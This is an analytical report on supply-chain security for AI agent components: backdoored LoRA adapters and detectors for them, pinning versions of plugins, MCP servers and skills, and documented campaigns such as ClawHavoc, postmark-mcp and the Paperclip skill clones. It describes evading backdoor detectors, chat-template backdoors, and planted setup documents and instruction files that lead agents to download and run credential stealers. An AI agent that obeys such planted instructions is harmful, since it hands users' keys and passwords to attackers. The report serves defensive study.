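For a rank-1 update, E is 1. For 16 equally strong directions it is 1/16.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, calculated E and four other statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. They fitted separate detectors for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, each using 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters. Each detector correctly classified all 100 new adapters it was tested on, of which 50 were harmless and 50 backdoored.

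That result covers only the two kinds of trigger used to fit the detector, and the researchers assumed an attacker who doesn't try to evade it. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 harmless adapters, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be nearly 6%, which would mean almost 6,000 false alarms on a hub with 100,000 harmless adapters. The detector also reads only attention matrices, so it can't see the changes made by a LoRATK backdoor, which are all in the feed-forward matrices. When the backdoor is merged with a benign adapter, the attention part comes entirely from the benign one.

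In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) tested their detector on attacks it had not seen. They built a collection of 13,300 harmless and backdoored adapters and trained a classifier on the attention weights. It recognised known attacks with an accuracy of 98% to 100%. They then trained it on each of four methods of backdooring a news classifier in turn and tested it on the other three. Accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of the 12 pairings, where guessing gives 50%, and 95% in the other. Training on three methods together raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%, so variety in the training data helps a great deal, although nobody can know in advance whether the next attack will resemble one of the three.

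Sun and colleagues also let an attacker train a copy of the detector and adjust the adapter's weights to fool it. They conclude that an attacker gives up a lot to evade detection, because the adapter then works less well. But in one setting, all the altered adapters escaped detection, their accuracy on normal inputs was still 96.9%, and the trigger worked 45.5% of the time on average. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger phrase again.

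A defender can also run the model on many test inputs and look for odd answers. Dong and colleagues assumed the defender knows what kind of request the trigger involves but not its wording. They ran 600 prompts of that kind through backdoored models, and at most 3.7% of the answers contained the attacker's text. Lelle put various phrases in front of the test prompts and measured how much they changed the filter's labels. This separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly when some of the phrases were close to the trigger, and caught 83–87% of the backdoored ones without a false alarm when none were. With a different trigger containing a made-up administrator's token, one of the method's two statistics failed completely.

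Lelle compared inspecting an adapter's weights with testing its behaviour across model sizes, and the results favour testing behaviour. AUC, a common measure of detection, is the probability that a random backdoored adapter gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A statistic computed from the weights had an AUC of 1.000 on the 1.5B model but 0.65 on the 7B model, where random differences between training runs outweighed the trace of the backdoor. The behavioural test still worked on the larger model with the same threshold. The 7B comparison included only four clean adapters, so its figures are rough.

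Removing a backdoor is no more certain than detecting one. Sun and colleagues cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 7.2%, with little loss of accuracy, by mixing in weights from the original model and training on clean data. Dong and colleagues found that their backdoors survived extra training on clean data, even after twice as many steps as the original training. A positive finding from any of these detection tools is a good reason to reject an adapter, but a negative one means much less unless the tool has been tested on that kind of attack.

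### Pinning an adapter together with its base model

A digest or signature of an adapter's weight file covers only B and A, but the model's behaviour depends on W + (α/r)BA, which includes the base weights W. Dong and colleagues' phishing adapter would have had the same digest in all four combinations, whether the backdoor worked 0% or 92% of the time.

Even α is usually stored outside the weight file. The widely used PEFT library keeps α and r in a small configuration file next to it. Doubling α there doubles the update without changing the weight file, so the second input in the rank-1 example would receive (30, 0, 0) instead of (15, 0, 0). A pin should therefore cover the adapter's whole folder, for example by specifying its commit.

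The base model needs its own pin because its name doesn't fix its revision, just as `latest` doesn't fix a package's version. A new revision changes W, and changes in earlier layers can also alter the vectors x that reach the adapter. An input for which a·x was zero may then give a nonzero value, even though a is the same.

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, matters for a similar reason. If its table of tokens and numbers changes, the same sentence reaches the model as different vectors. A trigger can also depend closely on the model and its tokens. In Lelle's results, with the same poisoned phrase, the Qwen adapter learned to respond to "RFC", while an adapter for Llama 3.2 1B responded to almost any opening that began with "per". Test results for one combination of adapter, model and tokenizer are therefore weak evidence of how another will behave.

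The chat template turns a conversation into the single text that the model receives, with markers for each speaker and sometimes standing instructions. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that files in the popular GGUF format keep the template as plain text beside the weights. Programs load it automatically, and an attacker can edit it with ordinary tools, without training the model. A changed template could add an instruction to every conversation without changing the adapter, so the adapter's digest would still match. A digest of the whole GGUF file would reveal the edit.

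A useful record for an adapter therefore looks like a lock file for the combination:

```
base model      <REPOSITORY> at <COMMIT>   sha256:<DIGEST-OF-WEIGHTS>
tokenizer       <REPOSITORY> at <COMMIT>   sha256:<DIGEST-OF-TOKENIZER>
chat template                              sha256:<DIGEST-OF-TEMPLATE>
adapter         <REPOSITORY> at <COMMIT>   sha256:<DIGEST-OF-ADAPTER>
                configuration              sha256:<DIGEST-OF-CONFIGURATION>
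other adapters  none
custom code     none
```

If the user loads a second adapter, it gets its own lines, together with the strength at which the program applies it.

Some publishers merge the adapter into the base model and release only the result. One digest then covers all the weights, but it doesn't show which adapter went into them. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting the update from the merged weights recovers the original weights. A user can instead subtract the exact base model from the merged one to recover the update, apart from rounding errors, but only if the publisher has stated the base revision.

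If any line of the record changes, the combination needs retesting, even if the adapter's line hasn't changed.

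## How do components reach an agent, and how do they change afterwards?

A record of exact versions helps only if the installer can fetch those versions again and nothing replaces them later. By default, most installers fetch the newest version they can find, and some keep fetching newer ones in the background. Claude Code's plugin system has detailed documentation, but Anthropic added to the system's rules repeatedly during 2026, so nearly everything below depends on the month.

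### A plugin entry in a marketplace

A Claude Code user first adds a marketplace and then installs a plugin from it by name. In a firm's marketplace.json, the entry for the accounting plugin might be:

```json
{
  "name": "invoice-tools",
  "source": {
    "source": "github",
    "repo": "example-firm/invoice-tools",
    "ref": "v2.0.0",
    "sha": "<40-CHARACTER-COMMIT>"
  }
}
```

In a plugin marketplace entry, the optional `ref` field names a branch or tag, and the optional `sha` field names a commit. According to Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* (September 2026 copy), if an entry has both, Claude Code checks out the commit, regardless of where the branch or tag points. If an entry has neither, the user gets the current state of the repository's default branch.

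The same documentation lists these source types:

| Source type | Where the files come from | What the entry can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Relative path | A folder in the catalogue's own repository | Nothing of its own; the files follow the catalogue |
| `github`, `url`, `git-subdir` | A Git repository, or a folder inside one | A branch or tag (`ref`) or a commit (`sha`) |
| `npm` | A package from npm or a private registry | A version or a range of versions |
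| `archive` (from version 2.1.224) | A zip file downloaded over HTTPS | A SHA-256 digest (`sha256`) |
| `command` (from version 2.1.229) | A directory that a command on the user's machine produces | The command, but not its output |

What users see before installing a plugin depends on where it comes from and how they run the install command. As of November 2026, running the command in an interactive Claude Code session opens a panel that can list the skills, hooks and servers the plugin will add. Anthropic notes that for a plugin from a local or custom marketplace, the panel may show only that Claude Code will discover the components at installation. Running the command in an ordinary shell installs the plugin without opening the panel.

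Claude Code then copies the plugin into a cache on the user's machine, in a folder named after the version, and installs eligible Node.js packages that the plugin depends on. Because of this copy, a change in the plugin's repository doesn't reach the user immediately. But if the user added the marketplace from a local directory and the plugin's source is a relative path, Claude Code reads the files directly from that directory and edits take effect at the next session, according to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation.

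### What counts as a new version

Claude Code decides whether to update a plugin by comparing version names. If a plugin's author sets the `version` field to `1.0.0`, for example, existing users keep their cached copy until the field changes. Anthropic calls this pinning, but the field doesn't identify a particular set of files. If the author pushes new commits and leaves the version at `1.0.0`, existing users keep the old files while new users of an unpinned entry get different files under the same version name.

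A plugin from Git that has no `version` field uses its commit identifier as its version, so every new commit counts as an update. If the plugin's catalogue entry has a `sha`, the update comes when the catalogue's owner changes the `sha` to a different commit.

An update can also add components that the user never selected. A plugin can declare other plugins as dependencies, and if a new version adds dependencies, an automatic update installs those too, according to Anthropic. A catalogue can also change what a user runs by renaming a plugin. Since version 2.1.193, Claude Code has let a catalogue map an old plugin name to a new one. It then loads the plugin under the new name and shows a one-line notice. If the renamed plugin comes from a remote source, the user has to reinstall it first.

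### Which marketplaces update automatically

Automatic updates are not on for every marketplace. Anthropic gives these defaults as of November 2026:

- They are on for `claude-plugins-official` and most of Anthropic's other official marketplaces, and for marketplaces that the user added from a claude.ai account. Two official ones, `knowledge-work-plugins` and `first-party-plugins`, are exceptions.
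- They are off for all others, including Anthropic's community marketplace, third-party marketplaces and local ones.

Users can change the setting for each marketplace. "Official only" is therefore close to the truth but slightly wrong in both directions.

When the setting is on, Claude Code refreshes the catalogue after a session starts and replaces the plugin copies on disk. The running session keeps the version it has already loaded. After the replacement, the user sees a message that names the updated plugin and suggests a reload but doesn't describe what changed. The next session loads the new version even if the user doesn't reload.

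Two kinds of plugin can change even if the user has switched this setting off. Plugins that a user or an employer turns on in a claude.ai account sync in the background when Claude Code starts in a terminal under that account. The other kind is a plugin with a `command` source. As of September 2026, Claude Code reruns the command once per session, and if the output has changed, it installs the result as a new version and usually reloads it in the running session. It asks the user to accept the command the first time and again if the command changes, but not when the same command produces different files.

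### Whether a plugin can be pinned

Claude Code plugins can be pinned to a commit with the `sha` field, and the commit identifier also serves as a content hash. The field appears in an archived copy of Anthropic's documentation from 18 February 2026 and in a copy from Anthropic's own site dated 15 June. Red Hat was therefore wrong about Claude Code in general when it wrote in August 2026 that plugin updates have "no version pinning, no content hash" and that anyone who reruns the install gets whatever is on the default branch. Anthropic says it uses the field to pin every plugin in its community marketplace, which holds third-party plugins that have passed automated screening.

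Red Hat's description does fit any Git entry that omits both `ref` and `sha`, as Anthropic's simplest example of a GitHub source does. The user specifies only a plugin name and a marketplace name in the install command, and the commit comes from the catalogue. Pinning a `sha` in the catalogue entry protects the user from changes in the plugin's repository, but the catalogue's owner can change the `sha` at any time.

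Pinning the catalogue itself to a commit would close this gap, but Claude Code doesn't support that. According to Anthropic's September 2026 documentation, a plugin source accepts both `ref` and `sha`, while a catalogue source accepts only `ref`. If a user adds `example-firm/catalogue@v2.0`, the firm can later move the tag `v2.0` to a different commit. This matters most for plugins with a relative path, which have no `sha` of their own, so their strongest pin through the normal route is a tag on the catalogue.

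With some work, a user or company can take over the choice of version from the original publisher in three ways. A user can clone the catalogue, check out the commit they reviewed, and add that folder as a local marketplace. Its relative-path plugins then change only when someone changes the folder. A company can write its own catalogue that lists other people's plugins, each with a `sha` the company has chosen. It can also build the plugins into a container image as a "seed directory", which Claude Code never writes to and doesn't update automatically.

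### Plugins in other agent programs

Codex gained plugins in the spring of 2026 and uses a similar arrangement, with a catalogue called `marketplace.json` and a local cache. Other programs have copied the catalogue format but handle pins differently. According to GitHub Next's documentation for apm, a package tool for agents, catalogue entries written for Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI can specify a commit as `sha` or under the older name `commit`, but they can't use npm sources. LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, has its own marketplace loader. The loader's reference lists an optional branch or tag for a catalogue source and explicitly excludes commits. Claude Code doesn't let users pin a catalogue source to a commit either.

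A reply in *Plugin Update & Version Management*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes how Cursor updates plugins. Plugins in its marketplace go through a review step, so the marketplace copy can lag behind the author's repository. In a team marketplace, an administrator can turn on automatic refreshing, and each user's editor then picks up changes when the user next returns to its window or restarts it. But a plugin that a user adds from a GitHub address stays at the commit from the day it was added, and even the reinstall button restores the same snapshot. This bug accidentally gives those users an immutable pin, but it also prevents them from getting security fixes through the update button.

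### MCP servers that a package runner starts

A local MCP server arrives by way of its launch command. For a server written in JavaScript, the settings often contain npx, which fetches a package from npm and runs it:

```json
{
  "accounts": {
    "command": "npx",
    "args": ["-y", "@example/accounts-server"]
  }
}
```

When the agent program runs this line, npx looks for a copy of the package on the machine. If there is none, npx downloads the package and its dependencies. It then starts the server. The `-y` option skips npx's request to confirm the installation, so a user can approve the settings entry once and never see a prompt for the download.

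The package name has no version after it, so the version the user gets depends largely on the date of the first run. When no version is given, current versions of npx generally reuse the cached copy. Python's equivalent, uvx, also takes the newest version on the first run and keeps it until someone clears or refreshes the cache or asks for another version. Two colleagues with identical settings can therefore run different versions of the server for months. A build machine that starts with an empty cache gets the newest release on every run. Adding `@latest` to the name makes the runner check for a newer release, so new code can arrive at any launch.

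Writing `@example/accounts-server@1.4.0` in the settings entry fixes the server's version. The runner may still install newer versions of the server's dependencies, because the settings entry is not a lock file.

Codex stores the command and its arguments in config.toml rather than in JSON, but the same npx line has the same effect. Plugins can contain such lines too. An example in Anthropic's *Plugins reference* from September 2026 starts a bundled server with `npx @company/mcp-server`, without a version, and Claude Code starts a plugin's servers automatically once the plugin is enabled. If a catalogue pins that plugin to a commit, the pin fixes the command, but npx still selects the package version. According to Anthropic, as of October 2026 a plugin can also specify a server bundle at an HTTPS address, in which case the files come from outside the plugin's repository.

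### Container images and remote servers

Some publishers package a server as a container image, a file system with the program and the libraries it needs, so one digest can cover them all. An image name such as `example/accounts-server:1.4` ends in a tag, which the publisher can move to another image. By default, Docker, the most common tool for running containers, downloads an image only if it isn't already on the machine, so a moved tag takes effect at the next download. If the user writes `example/accounts-server@sha256:<DIGEST>` instead, Docker accepts only the image with that digest.

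For a remote server, the settings hold only an address, and the server's operator can install new code between two requests. Red Hat points out that such a change needs no commit in the plugin's repository, so it triggers no review or automated tests there. MCP also lets a server announce that its list of tools has changed. The agent program can then fetch the new definitions mid-session, and the protocol doesn't require it to show the user the differences.

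### What the official MCP Registry records

The MCP project opened its official registry as a preview in September 2025. The registry stores descriptions of servers, and the programs themselves stay on npm, PyPI (the main registry of Python packages), container registries or the operator's own machines. An entry for the accounts server, shortened and in the format of late 2025, might contain:

```json
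{
  "name": "io.github.example-firm/accounts",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "packages": [
    {
      "registryType": "npm",
      "identifier": "@example/accounts-server",
      "version": "1.4.0",
      "transport": { "type": "stdio" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The first part of the name belongs to a GitHub account or internet domain that the publisher must prove they control. The entry can also give a source repository, launch arguments and the environment variables the server expects. The registry requires an exact package version and rejects ranges. To change the package details, publishers have to add a new version of the entry rather than edit the old one.

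These rules make an entry a better starting point than a bare npx line, but they don't guarantee that it includes a digest of the package. The format's field for a SHA-256 value is compulsory for MCPB bundles (zip files that contain a complete server) and optional for other packages. An npm entry without this value fixes a version number and relies on npm to return the same package for that number. An agent program also has to copy the exact version into its launch command, or npx will choose the version.

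The entry for a remote server records the server's address and connection type. It does not identify the code running there, and the format has no field for the tool definitions the server will send.

### Skills as copied folders

Anyone can install a skill without an installer by copying its folder to where the agent program looks for skills. The install line in OpenSkillIndex's *Claude-skill-registry claude-plugins-reference-2026*, a listing on a skill catalogue, clones only the newest commit of a repository's default branch into a temporary folder, creates the user's skills folder if necessary, and copies one subfolder into it.

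The copied skill stays the same until someone copies it again. But the command leaves Git's data in the temporary folder, so the installed skill has no record of the commit it came from. If the user later reads about a malicious version, they have to compare the files with the repository's history to find out whether they have it. Saving the commit identifier when copying would avoid this. A skill stored in a project's own repository, however, can change whenever the user pulls new commits.

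Several catalogues offer a command in place of the manual copy. Playbooks' *Maintaining a Marketplace* gives `npx playbooks add skill`, followed by a repository and the name of a skill. The command specifies no version for the skill or for the installer, which npx also fetches, so the user is trusting that neither has changed.

The skills.sh catalogue, which the hosting company Vercel launched in January 2026, works in much the same way. Its usual command is `npx skills add` with the name of a repository. In early 2026 the tool also recorded a hash of each installed skill folder, mainly to detect changes to the original. It replaced the installed copy only when the user ran its update command, but someone setting up a second machine with the usual command would still get the newest version.

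ClawHub is the skill registry of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Unlike a plain repository, it gives every published skill a version number. As of early 2026, `clawhub install` installed the newest version unless the user added `--version`, and the tool updated installed skills only on an explicit command. Before overwriting a skill, it compared the hash of the installed files with those of the published versions and, if none matched, asked the user whether to proceed. This check protects the user's own edits but doesn't establish whether the new version is safer than the old one.

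OpenClaw records which version or label the user requested when installing each plugin. Updating a plugin by name keeps the installed version if the user requested an exact one, and continues to follow the label if they chose a moving one such as `@beta`.

### Adapters and the revision argument

Programs usually load an adapter from Hugging Face by the name of its repository. With the PEFT library, the difference between a moving and a fixed version is one argument:

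```python
PeftModel.from_pretrained(base, "example/letters-lora")
PeftModel.from_pretrained(base, "example/letters-lora", revision="<COMMIT>")
```

The first line uses the branch `main`. While the machine is online, the library checks at each load whether the files on that branch have changed, and downloads any new ones. A program that runs overnight can therefore load a different adapter after a restart, and the only notice is a progress bar in its output. The second line always requests the same commit. The argument also accepts a branch or a tag, but either can later point to a different commit.

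The adapter's configuration file has fields for the base model's name and revision, and the revision can be empty. If it is, a program that finds the base model through this file gets whatever is on the base model's `main` branch, even if the user has pinned the adapter.

### The routes compared

The rows below describe default behaviour. The plugin rows follow Anthropic's documentation from September to November 2026, and the skills.sh and ClawHub row applies to early 2026.

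| Route | Who chooses the version | When new bytes can arrive | Is the user told? | Is an immutable pin available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code plugin, most official marketplaces | The catalogue's owner, or the plugin's author if the entry has no pin | After any session start | Yes, after the download | Yes for Git and zip sources, but the catalogue's owner sets it |
| Claude Code plugin, third-party marketplace | The same | When the user updates | The user starts the update | The same |
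| Claude Code plugin, `command` source | The program that the command runs | Once per session | Yes, after the change | No, only the command is fixed |
| MCP server through npx or uvx, no version given | The package's publisher | First run, or when the runner refreshes its copy | Usually not | Not in a plain launch line; a lock file can supply digests |
| MCP server as a container image | Whoever controls the tag | When Docker downloads the image again | Only in Docker's output | Yes, by digest |
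| Remote MCP server | The operator | At any time | Not necessarily | No, the user has no copy of the program |
| Skill copied from a repository | The repository's owner, at the time of copying | When the user copies it again | The user does the copying | Yes, by checking out a commit first |
| Skill through skills.sh or ClawHub | The repository's owner or the skill's publisher | When the user runs an update | The user starts the update | ClawHub offers version numbers; a manual copy from Git can use a commit |
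| Adapter from Hugging Face, no revision given | The repository's owner | At any load while online | Only by a progress bar | Yes, with a commit as the revision |

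## How have attackers used these components?

An attacker can make a component harmful before its first release or at any later point on its way to the user. The timing matters because a pin can keep a user on a harmless version only if one existed. So far, attackers have mostly used skills and MCP servers to steal passwords, access keys and email. Nearly all the public evidence comes from security companies, which count skills, downloads, installs or agents rather than people. Some of the figures come from the companies' own demonstrations.

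### The ClawHub campaign of early 2026

ClawHub, the registry of the OpenClaw agent, let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old publish a skill. *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, found 28 such skills published in the first three days and another 386 from 31 January to 2 February. Antiy CERT attributes 354 of the uploads on 31 January to a single account, hightower6eu. Koi Security (2026) disclosed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc.

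Most of these skills contained no malware. Their documentation looked professional, but a prerequisites section claimed that the skill needed a helper program. Windows users got a link to a zip file whose password kept virus scanners from reading its contents. Mac users were told to paste a command into the terminal that downloaded a program from the attackers' server. Koi identified that program as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys (which give access to remote machines) and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

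Installing one of these skills therefore did no harm until the user, or an agent with shell access, carried out the setup step. Koi also found six malicious skills outside the main campaign, and three of them needed no setup step. Two were working search tools for a betting market, but one line among hundreds gave the attacker a remote session on the machine whenever anyone ran a search. The third was disguised as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file to an outside address. According to Antiy CERT, that file holds the settings for paid AI services such as Claude.

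The attack was real, since both companies analysed the malware and one of the attackers' servers still responded when Koi contacted it. But neither company counted victims. The closest figure is Antiy CERT's count of 14,285 downloads for 60 malicious skills from one publisher that were still online on 5 February, an average of 238 each. A download doesn't show that anyone followed the setup instructions, and researchers also have to download skills to examine them.

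### Why the ClawHub counts differ

Published counts of malicious skills on ClawHub in February range from a few hundred to more than a thousand, mostly because the companies searched different collections. The first row below covers only the account hightower6eu. VirusTotal (2026), Google's file-scanning service, was still checking that account's skills at the time.

| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Where they looked | Malicious skills |
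|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 2 February | Skills from one account, as far as analysed | 314 |
| Koi Security | 1 February | All 2,857 skills in the catalogue | 341 |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | ClawHub's upload history | 1,184 |
| Koi Security | 16 February | A catalogue of more than 10,700 skills | 824 |

In Koi's first count, a snapshot of the catalogue, 12% of the skills were malicious. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and a Koi researcher checked every finding. The count is probably slightly off, because Koi assigns 335 skills to the main campaign, but its totals for the campaign's themes, such as wallet trackers and YouTube tools, add up to 345.

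Antiy CERT counted 1,184 malicious packages uploaded to ClawHub by 5 February, including skills that its operators had since removed. Most of the 1,184 were no longer in the catalogue, which held 3,498 skills after the first removals, so the count can't be used to calculate what share of the catalogue was malicious. Antiy CERT found 677 packages from the account hightower6eu, more than twice the number VirusTotal had reported three days earlier.

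SlowMist, a blockchain security company, counted 472 malicious skills. Antiy CERT's count of 1,184 is older and reflects a wider search, so the three counts (341, 472 and 1,184) don't show that the campaign grew through February.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, more than double its first count, but the catalogue had grown faster, so the malicious share fell from 12% to under 8%. The share was probably even lower among the skills that users could install that day, because Koi's running total appears to include skills that ClawHub had already removed. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a higher early share from Bitdefender, about 17%, but that applies only to the skills Bitdefender analysed.

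Koi's 12% is the best estimate of how likely a randomly chosen ClawHub entry was to be malicious at the start of February. It is weak evidence about skill authors in general, because Antiy CERT traced all 1,184 packages to 12 accounts, two of which had uploaded 90% of them. A few people with upload scripts could produce a similar percentage in any registry that publishes without review.

The companies that counted malicious skills also sell security products. Koi sells tools to control the software that employees install, and it uses its report to promote Clawdex, its scanner for ClawHub skills. Antiy CERT recommends its parent company's security software. ClawHub added automated screening after the February reports, but Unit 42 found five malicious skills between February and May that the screening had not blocked.

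Other attackers have since used the same approach on a larger scale. *AgentBaiting* (2026), by Island, which sells a browser for companies, describes more than 800 GitHub repositories that posed as skills or MCP servers and delivered malware, in a wave that peaked in April. Public catalogues listed them more than 600 times. They were part of an operation with about 7,600 malicious repositories and 14 million recorded downloads. The download count covers the whole operation, so it doesn't measure how many people wanted a skill or server.

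### postmark-mcp, harmless for fifteen versions

If a component is malicious from the start, a careful reviewer can find the malware before anyone in the organisation installs it. That review is less useful if the publisher changes the component afterwards. The best-known case is postmark-mcp, an npm package for sending email through Postmark. Its developer copied the code from Postmark's own repository.

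According to Koi Security, fifteen versions of the package worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email to an address the developer controlled. The intended recipients still got their mail and the tool reported success, so the results gave the user and the model no sign of the extra copy. Koi called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

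The package was clean for about two days, though Koi warns that a tool like this can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. The Hacker News (2025) dates the upload to 15 September 2025 and the harmful version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September. The harmful version was therefore available for roughly four times as long as all the clean ones together, and many users may have received it when they first installed the package. Pinning version 1.0.15 would have protected only people who had installed the package in its first two days. Many of them may have kept the clean version even without a pin, because npx generally reuses its cached copy.

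The damage estimates rest on very little evidence. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, and The Hacker News gives 1,643 in total, which fits a package that existed for less than two weeks. Koi assumed that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use and counted each as one organisation, which gives 300. At 10 to 50 emails a day each, that makes 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi presents this calculation as a guess. Only the downloads were measured, and one company can account for many of them if its build machines start with an empty cache.

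Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident. Even the fifteen harmless versions were therefore impersonations, and a user who looked for the server in Postmark's documentation would not have found this package. The developer deleted the package from npm after hearing from Koi, but that didn't remove it from machines that already had it. Koi, whose software flagged the new version, sells a gateway that checks packages before they reach a company's computers.

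### The clones on skills.sh

The attacker behind a campaign on Vercel's catalogue skills.sh also began by copying someone else's work, and let the copy collect installs before adding anything harmful to the skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the case from the public record. On 2 July 2026, a GitHub user set up an organisation with almost the same name as Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's entire source code into it, including its skills. By 5 July, skills.sh was showing 2,264 installs for one of the copied skills.

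On 11 July, the attacker added the same setup document in seven places in the repository. In it, the attacker told the agent that installing Paperclip required downloading a program from the attacker's server and running it directly. The program searched more than 100 places where developers keep credentials, including SSH keys, cloud logins and the settings of AI coding tools, and sent back what it found.

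A reviewer who opened only the SKILL.md files would have missed the attack, because those files still described ordinary tasks and referred the agent to the setup document only when it had to install or start Paperclip. Several skills contained no harmful instructions but directed the agent to another skill that did. These referrals exploit the staged loading of skills.

The program was on the server, not in the repository, so the attacker could replace it at any time without a new commit. A pin to a commit from 11 July or later would have kept the instruction from changing, but not the program that the agent downloaded. An earlier pin wasn't entirely safe either, because Paperclip's server code in the cloned repository had contained a hidden downloader since 6 July, even though the skills in the same commit were clean.

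The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, on 13 and 20 July. Researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second within one hour. The skills stayed in the catalogue for three weeks after the change and repeatedly appeared on its trending list. Zenity noticed them on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report. This is only one attacker, but the difference suggests that far fewer people were watching skills than Python packages.

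By 2 August, the counters on skills.sh added up to more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family of skills. Zenity stresses that they don't count unique users and that it doesn't know the number of victims. Most installs may have taken all six listed skills at once, in which case 1.7 million stands for fewer than 300,000 installations of the set. Zenity's figures fit this explanation. On 11 July, the leading skill had 7,800 installs and the six together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Later, individual counters stood near 300,000, or roughly a sixth of the total. Repeated installs on the same machine would reduce the number of users further, and the attacker could have produced some of the installs.

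Not every installation led to theft. Users who installed a skill before 11 July had a clean copy, which skills.sh's tool replaced only on an explicit update. Later copies could lead to theft only if the agent opened the setup document and carried out its instruction. When Zenity ran the skills in a test environment, the attacker's server delivered the program and the program collected credentials. How often the attack succeeded on real users' machines remains unknown.

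Zenity sells security software for AI agents and presented the research at the Black Hat security conference, as The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reported. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* cites 1.7 million "downloads" in its headline, but the article says these are not unique users. It also reports Zenity's warning that removal from the catalogue did not affect installed copies, which users have to delete themselves.

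### Skills taken over from their maintainers

A look-alike name can put off a careful user, but an attacker who takes over the original address doesn't need one. This can happen when a catalogue lists a skill only by the address of its GitHub repository. CraftedSignal's *Agent Skill Marketplace Supply Chain Attack via GitHub Account Hijacking* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The maintainer changes the name of their GitHub account. The catalogue keeps the old address.
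2. The old account name becomes available, and an attacker registers it.
3. The attacker creates a repository with the same name as the old one. The catalogue entry now leads to the attacker's files.

Users may not notice anything between the first step and the third, because GitHub forwards the old address to the new one until someone reuses it. The catalogue entry stays the same throughout, including its install count and any good reputation. The maintainer has done nothing wrong and still controls the real repository.

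AIR, which sells a vetted marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, calls its research on such takeovers SkillJacking. *Plugin4Shell*, AIR's September 2026 report on a separate flaw in how agent programs check pins, summarises the results. According to that summary, 925 skills already in use "were hijacked" through their repositories, which affected 134,000 agents.

The summary doesn't identify who took over the repositories or what the skills did afterwards, so the 925 takeovers may not all have been criminal, as the wording suggests. Researchers sometimes claim abandoned names themselves to prove a point or to keep attackers from getting them. AIR's account of an earlier experiment is another reason for caution, because it says the company "seized control" of more than 26,000 agents with a test skill that, as The Hacker News (2026) reported, only collected the user's email address.

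AIR's summary doesn't explain how it counted the 134,000 agents either. If the figure comes from install counters, it has the same problem as the 1.7 million on skills.sh, and it would also include copies that users installed before the takeover and never updated, which would still hold the original maintainer's files. The figure is best read as an upper estimate of how many agents could have received altered files. The count of 925 skills is more useful because it shows that the weakness was common.

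### A worm that spreads through publishers' accounts

Attackers can also steal the credentials a maintainer uses to publish new versions. Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in 2025, did this automatically. It ran when a developer installed an infected package, searched the machine for publishing credentials, and used them to release infected versions of that developer's packages. Other maintainers who installed those versions could then spread it further.

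The worm infected at least one well-known MCP server. OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious open-source packages, lists versions 2.4.10, 2.4.11 and 2.4.12 of Postman's MCP server as malicious and links them to reports on the worm's second wave. Postman makes tools for testing programming interfaces and is unrelated to the email service Postmark. Insisting on the publisher's official package would have protected users from postmark-mcp but not from this attack, because Postman's infected package was the official one. The OSV entry does not include the number of installations.

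A worm like this can also reach users who have never heard of the infected package. Suppose the accounts server from the invoice example uses a library, and the worm has stolen the library maintainer's credentials. Even if the user has pinned the server's version, npx may install the infected release of the library with it, and reviewing the server's code would not reveal the problem. A lock file from before the infection would prevent the infected release from being installed.

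In June 2026, a variant of the worm hit MCP-themed packages on PyPI. Servers started with uvx are exposed in the same way as those started with npx.

### Components that the agent installs itself

In most of these cases, a person chose the component or at least the catalogue it came from. An agent that can run shell commands can also install a component without being asked, or because an attacker has tricked it into doing so. Forever Security tested such an attack on Codex in October 2026 by planting an instruction file, which led Codex to install code. The test shows that the attack is possible, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used it against real users.

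Agent programs such as Codex read certain files in a project folder as guidance for working there. These files usually hold harmless conventions, such as how to run the project's tests. But anyone who can add a file to the project can write one, and a user who downloads a stranger's repository also downloads that stranger's instructions. OX Security's attack on the Windsurf editor worked similarly, with instructions hidden on a website.

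The setup document in the Paperclip clones shows that real attackers already write installation instructions for agents. In that case the user had installed a skill from a catalogue, but a user whose agent reads a planted instruction file may only have asked it to fix a bug, and has no reason to expect a new component. If the permission settings let the agent run package installers without asking, the user may never see the name of what it installed. Any lock file the installer then writes will record the attacker's version.

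## What does an immutable pin guarantee, and when does it fail?

An immutable pin guarantees that the bytes that run are the bytes someone chose. A reviewer records the digest H(c) of a file c, and the agent program then runs a file r only if H(r) = H(c). This guarantee holds regardless of which server supplied r or what the publisher has released since.

This holds only under four conditions, and researchers have shown since 2025 how each can fail in practice:

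1. The user's approval refers to the component's content and not just to its name.
2. The agent program checks what it received against the pin.
3. The pin covers every dependency.
4. The component fetches nothing more after the check.

None of the failures below required an attack on the hash function.

### Cursor remembered a name

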